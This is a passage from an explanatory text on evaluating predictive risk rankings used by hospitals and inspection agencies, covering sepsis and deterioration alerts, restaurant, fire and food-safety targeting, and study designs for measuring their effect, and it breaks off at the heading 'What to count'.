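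The nurse carries a tablet that shows each emergency patient as a coloured card. A black card means that the patient already meets the hospital's definition of sepsis, which the software checks every five minutes. A red card means that the patient is at high risk of meeting it within four hours, according to a model that recalculates the risk every hour. For each black or red card, the nurse reads the patient's record and phones the emergency physician in charge. The nurse adds the patient to a treatment list only if the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, and then checks that tests and antibiotics follow on time.

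In a silent run before the launch, about 14 patients a day met the definition and about 7 were at high risk. That is roughly one flag an hour, which gives the nurse time to read each record properly, but the physician has less time. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019 for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). One nurse said it could take an hour or two to reach a physician who was resuscitating somebody. Nurses also saved up calls to avoid interrupting, and sometimes waited for more information before calling. These delays can use up much of a four-hour warning. The hospital later told nurses not to call if the physician had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

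Nurses seldom argue when a physician rejects a flag. One nurse explained, "I'm looking at a computer screen. I don't actually see the patients themselves." That is a good reason to defer, but it leaves the physician as the only person who can overrule the model. Nurses also reported that some physicians at first feared a lawsuit if they dismissed a flag and the patient turned out to have sepsis, which would have made them less free to reject one.

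Sepsis Watch, like Epic's first sepsis model, uses physicians' orders as inputs, so its score is not always independent of the physician's opinion. One physician told the researchers that a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour after every order for blood cultures. In such a case, the score mostly reflects the physician's own suspicion, so a high score adds little evidence.

Nurses write a note in the record for each confirmed patient and can add a short comment to any card. Managers receive a weekly report with eight measures, which cover how many patients appear, how long they wait for a nurse's review, how many go on the treatment list and whether they are treated on time. None of the measures counts patients a physician ruled out who later had sepsis. Several physicians wanted to hear about cases they had missed but the software had caught.

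The model seems to work elsewhere. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, report AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.96 at four emergency departments in another health system. But the working relationships are harder to copy, because Duke's nurses and emergency physicians had rarely dealt with each other before, and the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week bringing them together in the month before the launch. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time.

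### Alerts that staff ignore

Physicians at Duke told Sandhu and colleagues that they were more likely to ignore a pop-up alert than a phone call. Ignoring pop-ups can be reasonable when most of them are wrong. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers two county emergency departments where Epic's first sepsis model sent pop-ups to physicians in 2023. Only 7.6% of the alerts were correct within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes, so about half came no earlier than the sepsis itself.

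A physician who has dismissed twelve false alerts may dismiss the thirteenth out of habit, even if it is real. To tell whether its staff are being careless or sensible, a hospital has to find out how many of the ignored alerts were real, not just how many were ignored.

Some children's hospitals make alerts harder to ignore by requiring a huddle, a short bedside meeting at which nurses and physicians decide whether a child has sepsis. *Time to Huddle* (Lowerre, Silverman and McGehee, 2018) describes a paper form that staff in Richmond, Virginia, filled in at each huddle so that they didn't miss any part of the first hour's treatment. Because a huddle takes several people away from other patients, the University of Michigan's children's hospital added a second screen. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that the hospital's first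 alert is deliberately broad and that the second screen comes before staff meet at the bedside.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compares two children's emergency departments before and after they introduced a commercial model. When a child's score passed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse's work and prompted staff to call a huddle.

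| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Visits with sepsis | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Children with sepsis admitted to intensive care | 87% | 84% |
| Children with sepsis who died within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |

Children with sepsis also received intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner, the only change clearly larger than chance would explain. The improvement in antibiotic timing was of borderline statistical significance, and the falls in deaths and intensive care admissions could easily be due to chance.

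The death rate may also have fallen partly because staff recorded sepsis in a larger share of visits after the model arrived. If the extra cases were mild, the death rate among children with sepsis would fall even if no more lives were saved. Deaths per 100,000 emergency visits barely changed, from 16.8 to 15.7. The evidence for faster treatment is more convincing, but gathering the team at the bedside could have contributed as much to it as the prediction did. The model was less accurate in these departments than its vendor had reported, so staff had more false alarms to sort out at the huddle.

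### Agreeing too readily

Staff can also trust a model too much. Nurses at Duke thought a colleague who didn't know sepsis well might rely on the score instead of thinking the case through. This was their opinion rather than a measured effect, and four of the 15 people interviewed had helped design the program.

The radiologists in the Singapore X-ray study removed the software's findings far more often than they added their own, so they did not accept everything it flagged. The software may have flagged too much and missed little, or the radiologists may have checked what it flagged and looked less hard for what it missed.

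Sepsis Watch has a similar gap, because the nurse phones only about black and red cards. One physician recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call. Reviewing flags can remove false positives but leaves false negatives undetected. Duke's physicians can still notice a missed case because they examine every emergency patient anyway, whereas restaurants near the bottom of an inspection list get no similar check.

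### Boston's two rankings

Boston tested two rankings with its restaurant inspectors in February and March 2016. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) analyses the results without naming the city, but an earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), identifies it as Boston. The city expected inspectors to visit every restaurant in their area twice a year, but they reached only 40% of them.

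Every two weeks, each inspector listed the restaurants they meant to visit next, usually 15 to 21. The city's data staff then added an equal number from each of two rankings. The simple ranking used only the average number of violations at a restaurant's past inspections. The complex one used a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, and combined past violations with information from Yelp such as ratings, prices and opening hours. It was the runner-up in a public contest, and the city chose it over the winner because its own staff would find it easier to run.

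The data staff removed duplicates and shuffled the combined list. The city asked inspectors, who saw no scores, to work down the list in order but left the final choice to them. In eight weeks they visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants listed.

The researchers compared restaurants that at least one method had ranked in its top 20. Minor violations count for one point, critical violations for two, and those most likely to cause illness for five.

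| Ranked in the top 20 by | Restaurants | Visited | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector only | 293 | 171 (58%) | 6.8 |
| The simple ranking only | 97 | 28 (29%) | 11.7 |
| The complex ranking only | 108 | 29 (27%) | 11.8 |
| More than one method | 176 | 52 (30%) | 14.5 |

Inspectors were twice as likely to visit a restaurant that only they had chosen as one that only a ranking had chosen, and nearly every inspector showed this preference. They had time for only 42% of these restaurants, so skipping one was not necessarily an override, but if they had followed the shuffled order, they would have visited about 42% of each group.

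### What the overrides cost

The averages in the table give a rough estimate of how much inspectors missed by departing from the list. They found about 9.2 points per visit over the 280 visits, and would have found about 10.3 if they had visited 42% of every group. The difference is about 1.1 points a visit, or a tenth of what they could have found. In the 2019 draft, restaurants on the inspectors' own lists averaged about 8 points, so by this estimate the city still got about half of the improvement that the combined list offered.

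Glaeser and colleagues conclude that better predictions did not lead to better decisions, which seems too strong given these figures. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), concludes more cautiously that the improvements "do not fully translate into improved decisions".

Even the estimate of a tenth assumes that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as dirty as those they visited from the same list. Nobody inspected the skipped ones, so this is another case of selective labels. The listed restaurants that inspectors visited averaged about 13 points. If the skipped ones would have averaged about 10, following the list would have found no more than the inspectors did.

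To test whether inspectors had picked out the dirtier restaurants, Glaeser and colleagues checked whether the inspectors had visited mainly the highest-placed ones in each ranking. The inspectors had not. However, the researchers also found that a restaurant's position within the top 20 made almost no difference to how many violations it had, so their test could have missed inspectors choosing the dirtier ones. They accept that the skipped restaurants may have been much cleaner.

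When city staff later asked inspectors why they had departed from the list, the most common answer was distance. The data provide little support for this, since inspectors often travelled past the nearest unvisited restaurant on one of the rankings to reach one farther away. Inspectors also did not clearly favour overdue restaurants. The ones they visited had gone an average of 181 days without an inspection, compared with 172 for the ones they skipped. Inspectors believed that chains, seafood restaurants and older businesses were riskier, and the restaurants that only they had chosen were older, averaging 7.3 years compared with 3.2 for the simple ranking and 1.7 for the complex one.

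Boston kept experimenting with targeting for a few years and then went back to its old system. Other cities have had similar trouble. Of the 29 departments that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed, seven had used data to guide inspections, and all seven left the choice to inspectors. In one department, 14 of the 36 inspectors never looked at the recommendations, and only four looked at them every week.

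### Why the simple ranking did nearly as well

The simple ranking's picks averaged almost exactly as many points as the complex ranking's, but the comparison is based on only 57 visits. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in favour of the simple ranking to about 4 in favour of the complex one, so either ranking could be up to a third better. The study supports using a simple ranking in a city that has no ranking, but it does not show that the Yelp data were useless.

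A similar result is plausible elsewhere, because a restaurant's record already contains much of the information that helps predict its next inspection. A model with many variables is also more likely than a plain average to fit chance patterns in old data that won't recur. Both rankings may partly reflect how strict past inspectors were, as Chicago's model did. Boston moves its inspectors to a new area every two years, which should reduce that effect but not eliminate it.

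A simple ranking is also easier to overrule sensibly. An inspector who knows that a restaurant is on the list because of past violations can ask whether it has since changed owners or replaced its refrigerator. This is much harder with a random forest, because the inspector can't easily tell why it ranked the restaurant highly. Every department interviewed that had tried more sophisticated methods had gone back to simpler ones.

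### Whether inspectors should see the score

An inspector who knows what to expect can set aside enough time and read the earlier reports before a visit. But expecting trouble may also make the inspector look harder or judge more strictly. The UK's food agency has raised this concern about letting inspectors see predictions.

Suppose two groups of 100 restaurants each include 20 with a violation, and inspectors see high scores for the first group and low scores for the second. If they notice 90% of the violations in the first group and 70% in the second, they will record 18 and 14. The next model, trained on those records, will rate the first group nearly 30% riskier, although the groups differed only in what the inspectors expected.

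The City of Chicago avoided this problem in its simulation by calculating the scores after inspectors had finished their visits, but a city that wants to use its scores can't do that. Boston shuffled its list to hide each restaurant's position, but inspectors knew which restaurants they had listed themselves, so they could work out which ones the city had added. The city had also told them that it was looking for places more likely to have violations. If inspectors searched those kitchens more thoroughly, that explains some of the five-point gap between the rankings' picks and their own.

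The best compromise is probably to show inspectors the facts they can use and hide the score. An inspector who reads "the refrigerator was too warm at the last two visits" knows what to check, which isn't clear from "38% risk." Past findings can also raise inspectors' expectations, so a city should measure the effect. It could show the score for a random half of visits and compare what inspectors find, or have a second inspector who hasn't seen the score repeat a sample of visits. *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* describes a broadly similar experiment in King County, which includes Seattle. Researchers randomly assigned half of the county's food inspectors to a four-month trial of peer review aimed at making inspections more accurate and consistent.

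A hospital has to show a warning to the staff who must act on it, but it can decide how much detail to include. Nurses at Duke see a colour instead of a number. After the interviews, the hospital also made the line showing each patient's risk over time less prominent.

### When human review is a real check

In an invented example, a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom are real cases, and a reviewer dismisses half of the flags.

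| Reviewer | Real cases among the 50 dismissed | Real cases among the 50 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Has examined the patients | 2 | 18 |
| Is too rushed to do more than guess | 10 | 10 |

The two reviewers override the model equally often, so the override rate cannot show which of them is useful. Suppose, as in the earlier threshold example, that finding a real case is worth 19 needless examinations. The first reviewer avoids 48 needless examinations, worth about 2.5 cases, and misses 2 real ones, for a small net gain. The guesser avoids 40, worth about 2.1 cases, but misses 10, for a net loss. Under this weighting, dismissing flags helps only if fewer than 5% of the dismissed patients are real cases.

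To review a ranking well, a reviewer needs information that the model lacks. A nurse who rereads the same vital signs the model used can do little more than repeat its calculation, while a physician at the bedside may see that a fast heartbeat comes from pain. Getting that information takes time, which an emergency physician answering a phone call may not have. The reviewer must also be free to disagree with the model without being punished if a reasonable decision turns out badly.

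To find out whether its reviewers are any good, a hospital has to log every flag, accepted or dismissed, with the reviewer's reason, what staff did next and what happened to the patient. Somebody then has to analyse the log. An inspection department needs a similar log, and it also has to visit a random sample of the sites its inspectors skipped. In Boston, a few dozen such visits would have given a first indication of whether inspectors were skipping the cleaner restaurants.

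An analysis of overrides may well show that they do harm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding on bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than random choice. The figure may not apply to hospitals, because a physician who has examined a patient may have more to add than a judge. About one judge in ten did not do worse than the algorithm, and an organisation can identify such people only if it logs overrides.

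Taking the choice away from staff also has drawbacks. More than 70% of the departments that Glaeser and colleagues interviewed rated inspectors' discretion as very important. One manager gave the example of restaurants near a baseball stadium, which get busier and more likely to have lapses as the season approaches. Two departments said discretion helped prevent burnout. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, show mathematically that an employer may do better to let a person decide even when the AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants, because people put more effort into learning about a case if the decision is theirs.

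Organisations can reduce harmful overrides without forbidding them by accounting for the staff's legitimate reasons in the ranking. Boston's inspectors mostly gave distance as their reason for overriding it, so the city could have grouped the riskiest restaurants by neighbourhood before handing out the lists. An inspector who still skipped one would have needed a different reason, which the city could have recorded and checked.

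## Testing whether the ranking improves outcomes

A hospital can have an accurate model and careful reviewers and still save very few patients. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 patients are deteriorating on a given day and the model flags 18 of them. Suppose staff already know about nine of those 18, reach six of the other nine in time, and save one in three of the patients they reach. They would save two patients that day because of the model. Raising the model's sensitivity from 60% to 70% would save one more patient every three days, while reaching all nine in time would save one more every day.

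Two trials at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis show that an accurate alert may do little by itself. In *A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration* (2013), Bailey, Chen and colleagues sent alerts to nurses on some general wards and withheld them on others. Patients who met the alert criteria were about five times as likely as other patients to go to intensive care and nine times as likely to die, so the model did identify patients at high risk. But sending the alerts did not change how often patients went to intensive care or died.

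The hospital then tried sending alerts to its rapid response team. *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that patients whose alerts went to the team stayed in hospital for an average of 8.4 days, compared with 9.4 for the rest. Death rates were similar, at 7.3% and 7.7%, but the trial, with 571 patients, was too small to reliably detect even a halving of the death rate.

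### Designs that can show an effect

The easiest test compares outcomes before and after a system is introduced. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) did this in two ward areas of a British hospital. The system had no predictive model and only relayed abnormal vital signs to an emergency team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). Over the same period, the number of patients with "do not attempt resuscitation" orders rose from 99 to 135, so either the patients or the doctors' decisions about them had changed too. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the system's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, which is also the problem with Chicago's record after 2015.

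Randomisation avoids this by letting chance decide who gets the alerts. If a hospital randomises individual patients, however, the same nurse may care for both groups and start treating them all differently. Trials therefore often randomise whole wards. The price is a less informative sample, because patients on one ward share staff and tend to have similar illnesses. The usual correction divides the number of patients by:

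1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of patients per ward and r measures how alike outcomes are within a ward, from 0 to 1. With 800 patients per ward and an r of only 0.01, the divisor is about 9, so 60,000 patients randomised by ward provide as much information as roughly 6,700 randomised individually.

Managers who have already decided to buy a system may refuse to leave half their wards without it. They can still introduce it in stages and let chance decide the order. Researchers then compare wards that have the system with wards still waiting for it in the same month. If managers choose the order themselves, researchers can compare how much outcomes changed in each group:

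effect = (after − before, with alerts) − (after − before, without alerts)

This is called difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the alerts.

A hospital that already uses a threshold can also compare patients just above it with patients just below. If alerts begin at a score of 65, patients whose scores peak at 64 and 66 should be about equally ill, but staff get an alert only for the second group. A sudden drop in bad outcomes at 65 is then probably due to how staff respond to the alert. This method requires no change to anyone's care, but it shows the effect only for patients near the threshold, and most hospitals have few of them.

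### Kaiser Permanente, Toronto and Stanford

Kaiser Permanente introduced its Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals in northern California between August 2016 and February 2019. The model estimates each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. It raises an alert when that risk reaches about 8%. This threshold produces roughly one new alert a day for every 35 patients and catches about half of those who deteriorate. By the harm-based rule, a threshold of 8% implies that finding one real case justifies 11 or 12 needless examinations. The threshold also keeps the workload small enough for a remote team.

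Nurses in that team read the flagged patient's record before anyone at the hospital hears about the alert. If they think the alert deserves attention, they call the hospital's rapid response nurse, who examines the patient and speaks to the physician. Ward staff therefore don't have to deal with the raw alerts.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared two groups of hospital stays in which a patient reached the threshold, 15,487 after the system went live and 28,462 at hospitals that did not have it yet. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system. If 20 in every 100 flagged patients would otherwise have died, a 16% reduction would mean about three fewer deaths per 100.

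The comparison is good because the same score selected both groups and the count of deaths includes those after patients went home. But Kaiser did not randomize the order in which hospitals started, and the comparison patients came more often from earlier years, so care that was improving anyway could explain part of the difference.

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto started using a model called CHARTWatch in late 2020. According to *From compute to care*, the software sorts the general medicine patients into risk groups every hour. It sends high-risk alerts to phones that the medical teams and the charge nurse carry around the clock, and emails the charge nurses a list twice a day. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of such studies in nursing, notes that nurses used the risk groups to decide how closely to monitor patients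 and which nurse to assign to each.

In *Clinical evaluation of a machine learning–based early warning system for patient deterioration*, Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) studied 13,649 general medicine admissions and 8,470 admissions to specialist wards that had no alerts. Deaths among general medicine patients who were not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, an adjusted reduction of 26%, which news reports often quote. Deaths on the specialist wards also fell, by 11%.

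Dividing one change by the other gives a reduction of about 17% that CHARTWatch might explain. If the two estimates are independent, the margin of error runs from a reduction of nearly half to an increase of about a third. The result is encouraging, but the study is too small to show whether the system saved lives. The pandemic also makes the earlier years a poor guide to what would have happened without the system.

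Gallo and colleagues could use the third method because Stanford had a threshold of 65. Of the 9,938 patients in their study, 963 had scores close enough to the threshold for the main comparison. Patients just above it were 10.4 percentage points less likely than those just below it to have an emergency team called, go to intensive care or suffer a cardiac arrest. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger than the estimate.

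The choice of outcome adds some doubt. If an alert has already brought a nurse and physician together, they may feel less need to call the emergency team, even if the patient is no better. A fall in calls would then reflect a change in procedure rather than in patients' health. Deaths are less likely to be affected in this way, but a study of this size has too few of them near the threshold to compare.

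### The randomised hospital trials

CONCERN is a warning system that looks for patterns in a patient's file that suggest a nurse is worried, and shows the resulting risk to the whole team. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, nurses record their concerns throughout the file, for example in comments beside vital signs, but colleagues rarely read them. The system may therefore make a physician aware of something the nurse already knows.

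*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) describes the plan for a trial that randomised wards, and *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (2025) reports the results. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays on 74 wards in two American health systems, and half the wards used CONCERN. On those wards, patients' risk of dying at any given point in their stay was 36% lower than on the other wards, stays were 11% shorter, and unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common.

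The rise in transfers may well be a good sign, if physicians moved patients who would otherwise have died on the ward to intensive care earlier. But a study that counted intensive care transfers as failures, as the Stanford study did, could have found CONCERN harmful. The reduction in deaths is surprisingly large for a system that mainly gives existing staff more information, and it is more than twice Kaiser's. A trial at other hospitals would show whether the result can be repeated.

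*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reports a Saudi trial of a much simpler alert, which goes off when a patient has two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Forty-five wards in five hospitals switched it on in random order between 2019 and 2021, and the trial included 60,055 patients. After adjustment, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower with the alerts.

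After an alert, staff were 30% more likely to test lactate and more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids. But patients in the screening group also had more cases of *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can cause, and more of them started dialysis or similar treatment. The trial coincided with the pandemic, and its staggered design can account for that only if the pandemic affected all the wards in much the same way.

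In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tested Epic's first sepsis model in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland. They randomised individual patients, 598 of whom were in the main analysis. In one group, both the emergency team and a pharmacist could see the model's warning. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent slightly more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. So even a model with poor accuracy may help if staff are ready to act on its warnings.

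| Study | What it compared | Main result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente | Hospitals with the system and hospitals still waiting | 16% lower risk of death within 30 days | 10% to 22% lower |
| Toronto | The same wards before and after | 26% lower risk of non-palliative death | 0% to 45% lower |
| Stanford | Patients just above and just below the threshold | 10.4 points fewer emergencies | 0.8 to 20.1 points fewer |
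| CONCERN | Wards randomised to have the system or not | 36% lower risk of death | 22% to 47% lower |
| Saudi Arabia | Wards that started in random order | 15% lower risk of death in hospital | 7% to 23% lower |

The results in the table can't be used to rank the models, because the studies counted different deaths among different patients, and Kaiser's figure covers only patients who reached the threshold.

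### The model or the people who answer it

Each of these studies tested a model together with changes in how staff worked. Kaiser added a model, a remote team and a fixed procedure for responding, so its lower death rate could come mostly from experienced nurses taking a second look at sick patients. The Toronto hospital combined CHARTWatch with new routines for staff. A hospital that bought only the software could not expect the same results.

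Separating the effect of the alerts from that of the extra nurses would take four groups of wards. In an invented example, wards with neither have 20 deaths per 1,000 patients, wards with only the alerts have 19, wards with only the extra nurses have 17, and wards with both have 15. Of the five deaths prevented per 1,000 patients, the extra nurses account for three and the alerts for one. The combination prevents the fifth, because the alerts help the extra nurses choose whom to see. If a trial compared only the wards with neither and the wards with both, a vendor might credit all five to the model.

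The two St. Louis trials come closest to testing whether the ranking improves outcomes. Alerts to ward nurses had no measurable effect, while alerts to a rapid response team shortened hospital stays. This suggests that the response to an alert matters a great deal, although the trials took place at different times and neither showed an effect on deaths.

The Saudi trial shows that a rule with three signs can help patients, but not whether a better model would have helped more. To choose between a simple rule and a machine-learning model, a hospital needs a different kind of trial, in which all the wards have the same response team and only the source of the alerts differs. A more accurate list should help if staff can reach only a few patients, but much of the benefit may come from having any reliable prompt to check on a patient again.

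### The fire trial in Washington, DC

Washington's fire department cannot inspect every building each year. *Can predictive models find apartments and businesses at risk of fires?* describes a model that The Lab @ DC, the city government's research team, built to help inspectors choose which buildings to inspect. The model used public records and the department's fire data to rank commercial buildings, including apartment buildings with more than four units, by fire risk.

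The researchers used the model to sort the buildings into eight groups by predicted fire risk, and buildings in the top three groups were far more likely to have fires than the rest. They then ran a randomised trial in which they encouraged inspectors to visit buildings from a list of the roughly 1,500 in the top group. Inspectors who worked from the list found no more fire code violations than they usually did.

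The Lab gives two likely reasons. Violations are common in commercial buildings, so inspectors find many wherever they go. Inspectors also may not enter some of the places where fires are most likely to start, such as apartment kitchens, so a tenant who leaves a pan on the stove can raise a building's fire risk without creating a violation that inspectors can cite.

In a wider set of buildings, the researchers found more violations in the top half of risk scores than in the bottom half. This is weaker evidence than the trial, because nobody assigned inspectors to the two halves at random. Inspectors may have visited lower-risk buildings for different reasons, or searched them less thoroughly.

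Both findings can be true if inspectors already went mostly to riskier buildings. Suppose inspectors find violations at 60% of buildings in the top half and 40% in the bottom half, and that the riskiest buildings are no worse than the rest of the top half. If nine in ten of their usual visits go to the top half, they find violations 58% of the time. Inspecting only the riskiest buildings would raise this to 60%. A trial would need about 9,500 inspections in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting so small a difference.

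After the trial, the city changed its dashboard to show inspectors only whether a building is in the "high" or "low" half, instead of a numerical score. This fits the evidence, though the trial did not test whether the simpler display leads to better inspections. Firefighters will also use the scores to plan and rehearse for fires in high-risk buildings. This use seems to suit the model better, because a rehearsal is useful wherever a fire is likely, even if the building has no violations.

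Tests on old records would probably have made the inspection plan look more promising. Fire Underwriters Survey's *FUS Building Fire Risk Validation Project* reordered past inspections in Vancouver by predicted risk. The share of severe violations found in the first quarter of inspections rose from 15% to 44%. Inspecting in random order would have found about 25%, so part of that gain came from replacing an order that was worse than chance. The exercise could not test what inspectors would do with a new list.

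### Two other field tests

A model for housing inspections in Washington did even worse. In 2018 inspectors checked the outsides of 260 rental properties that the model had picked as likely to violate the housing code. The Lab @ DC's *Can we predict housing code violations?* reports that inspectors found violations at 24% of these properties, compared with 50% in the agency's random inspections. The researchers could not establish why. Changes in how staff entered data may have made the model less accurate, and inspectors may have been unable to see most violations from outside.

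A fairer test would have included outside-only inspections of randomly chosen properties. Even so, the trial was cheap and useful, because the agency decided not to use the model. It kept a by-product of the project, a program that picks properties at random, which an employee had previously done by hand from a spreadsheet of thousands.

In October 2024, officials in Hangzhou, China, tried a model for deciding where to take food samples. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built it from more than 11 million test records and describe it in *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions*. On past data, it predicted which cities would be at high risk the following month with an AUROC of 0.91, though the researchers left out the cities and months that were hard to classify. For the field test, the researchers adapted the model to score 11 types of location,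 such as restaurants and farmers' markets.

Officials drew up one plan for 100 samples without the model and another for 100 with it. Nine samples failed under the first plan and 11 under the second. A difference of two samples could easily be due to chance, though the researchers present it as an improvement. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 percentage points fewer failures with the model to 10 points more. Confirming a true rise from 9% to 11% would take around 3,500 samples per plan.

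| Type of location | Samples without the model | Failures | Samples with the model | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers' markets | 37 | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Fresh food stores | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wholesale markets | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Restaurants | 20 | 2 | 41 | 4 |
| Small grocery stores | 4 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Others | 2 | 0 | 15 | 3 |

Farmers' markets had the highest predicted risk, and about a fifth of their samples failed under each plan. The officials had originally put 37 samples there by their own judgement. After seeing the model's scores, they cut this to 15. They seem to have treated any type of seller with a score above about 0.1 as risky and divided the samples almost evenly among those types. If they had kept their original plan and only moved the 23 samples from fresh food stores to farmers' markets, they could have expected about 13 failures, more than under either plan.

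The researchers count skipping fresh food stores as a success because none of the 23 samples taken there failed. But with so few samples, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. If officials keep skipping those stores, they will have no new records for checking whether the model is right.

### FINDER's inspections

Field trials provide stronger evidence for Google's FINDER, which links restaurant visits to later searches about food poisoning. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (Sadilek, Caty et al., 2018) describes trials in Las Vegas in 2016 and in Chicago over the following winter. Each morning the software sent the health department a list of suspect restaurants. Inspectors did not know which of their visits came from the list, so they had no reason to search those kitchens more thoroughly.

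| Reason for the inspection | Inspections | Restaurants found unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| FINDER, both cities | 132 | 52.3% |
| Routine, both cities | 9,495 | 22.7% |
| FINDER, Chicago only | 71 | 52.1% |
| Complaint, Chicago only | 1,291 | 39.4% |

In percentage terms, FINDER restaurants were a little over twice as likely to be unsafe as the others. The paper reports them as 3.1 times as likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when the outcome is common. FINDER restaurants also had more critical violations, with an adjusted average of 0.40 per restaurant compared with 0.21.

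FINDER may do better than complaints partly because customers blame the wrong restaurant. In 38% of cases, the software traced the likely source to somewhere other than the last place the person had eaten. But the software inferred these sources, and no laboratory confirmed the source of anyone's illness.

Nobody chose restaurants at random for FINDER, although Bhat and colleagues call it a randomised trial. The comparison is still good evidence that the software finds unsafe restaurants, because that claim concerns the restaurants on its list. It is weaker evidence on whether a city should adopt the software. FINDER accounted for 69 of the more than 2,700 unsafe restaurants that inspectors found in the two trials, and a smaller share of the restaurants on a longer list would probably be unsafe, because the first ones listed had the strongest signals. Google employed three of the researchers,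 and the data are not public.

The trials also did not measure how many people FINDER kept from getting ill. If it gets a restaurant inspected three months sooner, it could keep many customers from getting ill. But the violation the inspector finds may not be what made people ill, and the restaurant may have thrown out the bad food before the inspector arrives.

### Violations found and harm prevented

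Cities usually judge inspection models by the number of violations inspectors find, because they can count these within weeks. But finding a violation prevents harm only if the owner corrects it, keeps it corrected, and the violation would otherwise have been likely to hurt somebody. Counting violations also ignores how dangerous each one is, so a model that leads inspectors to 60 missing exit signs scores higher than one that leads them to 20 locked exits, even though locked exits are more dangerous.

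Inspections can also prevent harm without finding any violations, if owners clean up because they expect a visit. Successful deterrence lowers the number of violations, which is why Kannan and colleagues see Chicago's rising count as partly a failure.

Accurate predictions of harm don't show that a ranking improves outcomes either. Carnegie Mellon University reports that a model in Pittsburgh rated 57 commercial properties at highest risk of fire, and that 50 of them had some kind of fire incident within a year. The forecast is impressive, but preventing most of those fires would have made it look inaccurate.

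The best evidence about harm prevented comes from workplace inspections. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration once ran a programme that chose some of its inspections at random from a list of workplaces with many injuries. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this random selection to compare inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones. On average, an inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

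The researchers then used machine learning to estimate where inspections would prevent the most injuries. They estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections. This method is much closer to ranking by benefit than predicting violations is, but it was possible only because the agency had randomly left some workplaces uninspected. The estimated gain comes from a simulation, since inspectors never used the new list. The injury counts also come from employers, who may change how they report after an inspection.

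A fire department could copy the random part of this design, but the trial could take years. If 5% of high-risk buildings have a fire each year and an inspection lowers that to 4%, a trial would need about 6,700 buildings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Washington's top-risk group has about 1,500 buildings, so the city would need to run the trial for about nine years or join with other cities.

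## Monitoring the model and deciding when to stop

A model that passed its tests can become less accurate in use, because patients, buildings and working habits change while the formula stays the same. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a sepsis model that links orders for a lactate test with sepsis. If a new hospital policy makes the test more common, the link weakens and the model's predictions get worse.

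The decline can also be slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model on intensive care patients from 2017 to 2019 after training it on patients from 2008 to 2010. Out of every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case than in the earlier years and wrongly flagged seven more people. Few nurses would notice a change that small over nine years. As *Augmentation or erosion* points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a model across a whole population, so someone has to track its errors.

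### What to count

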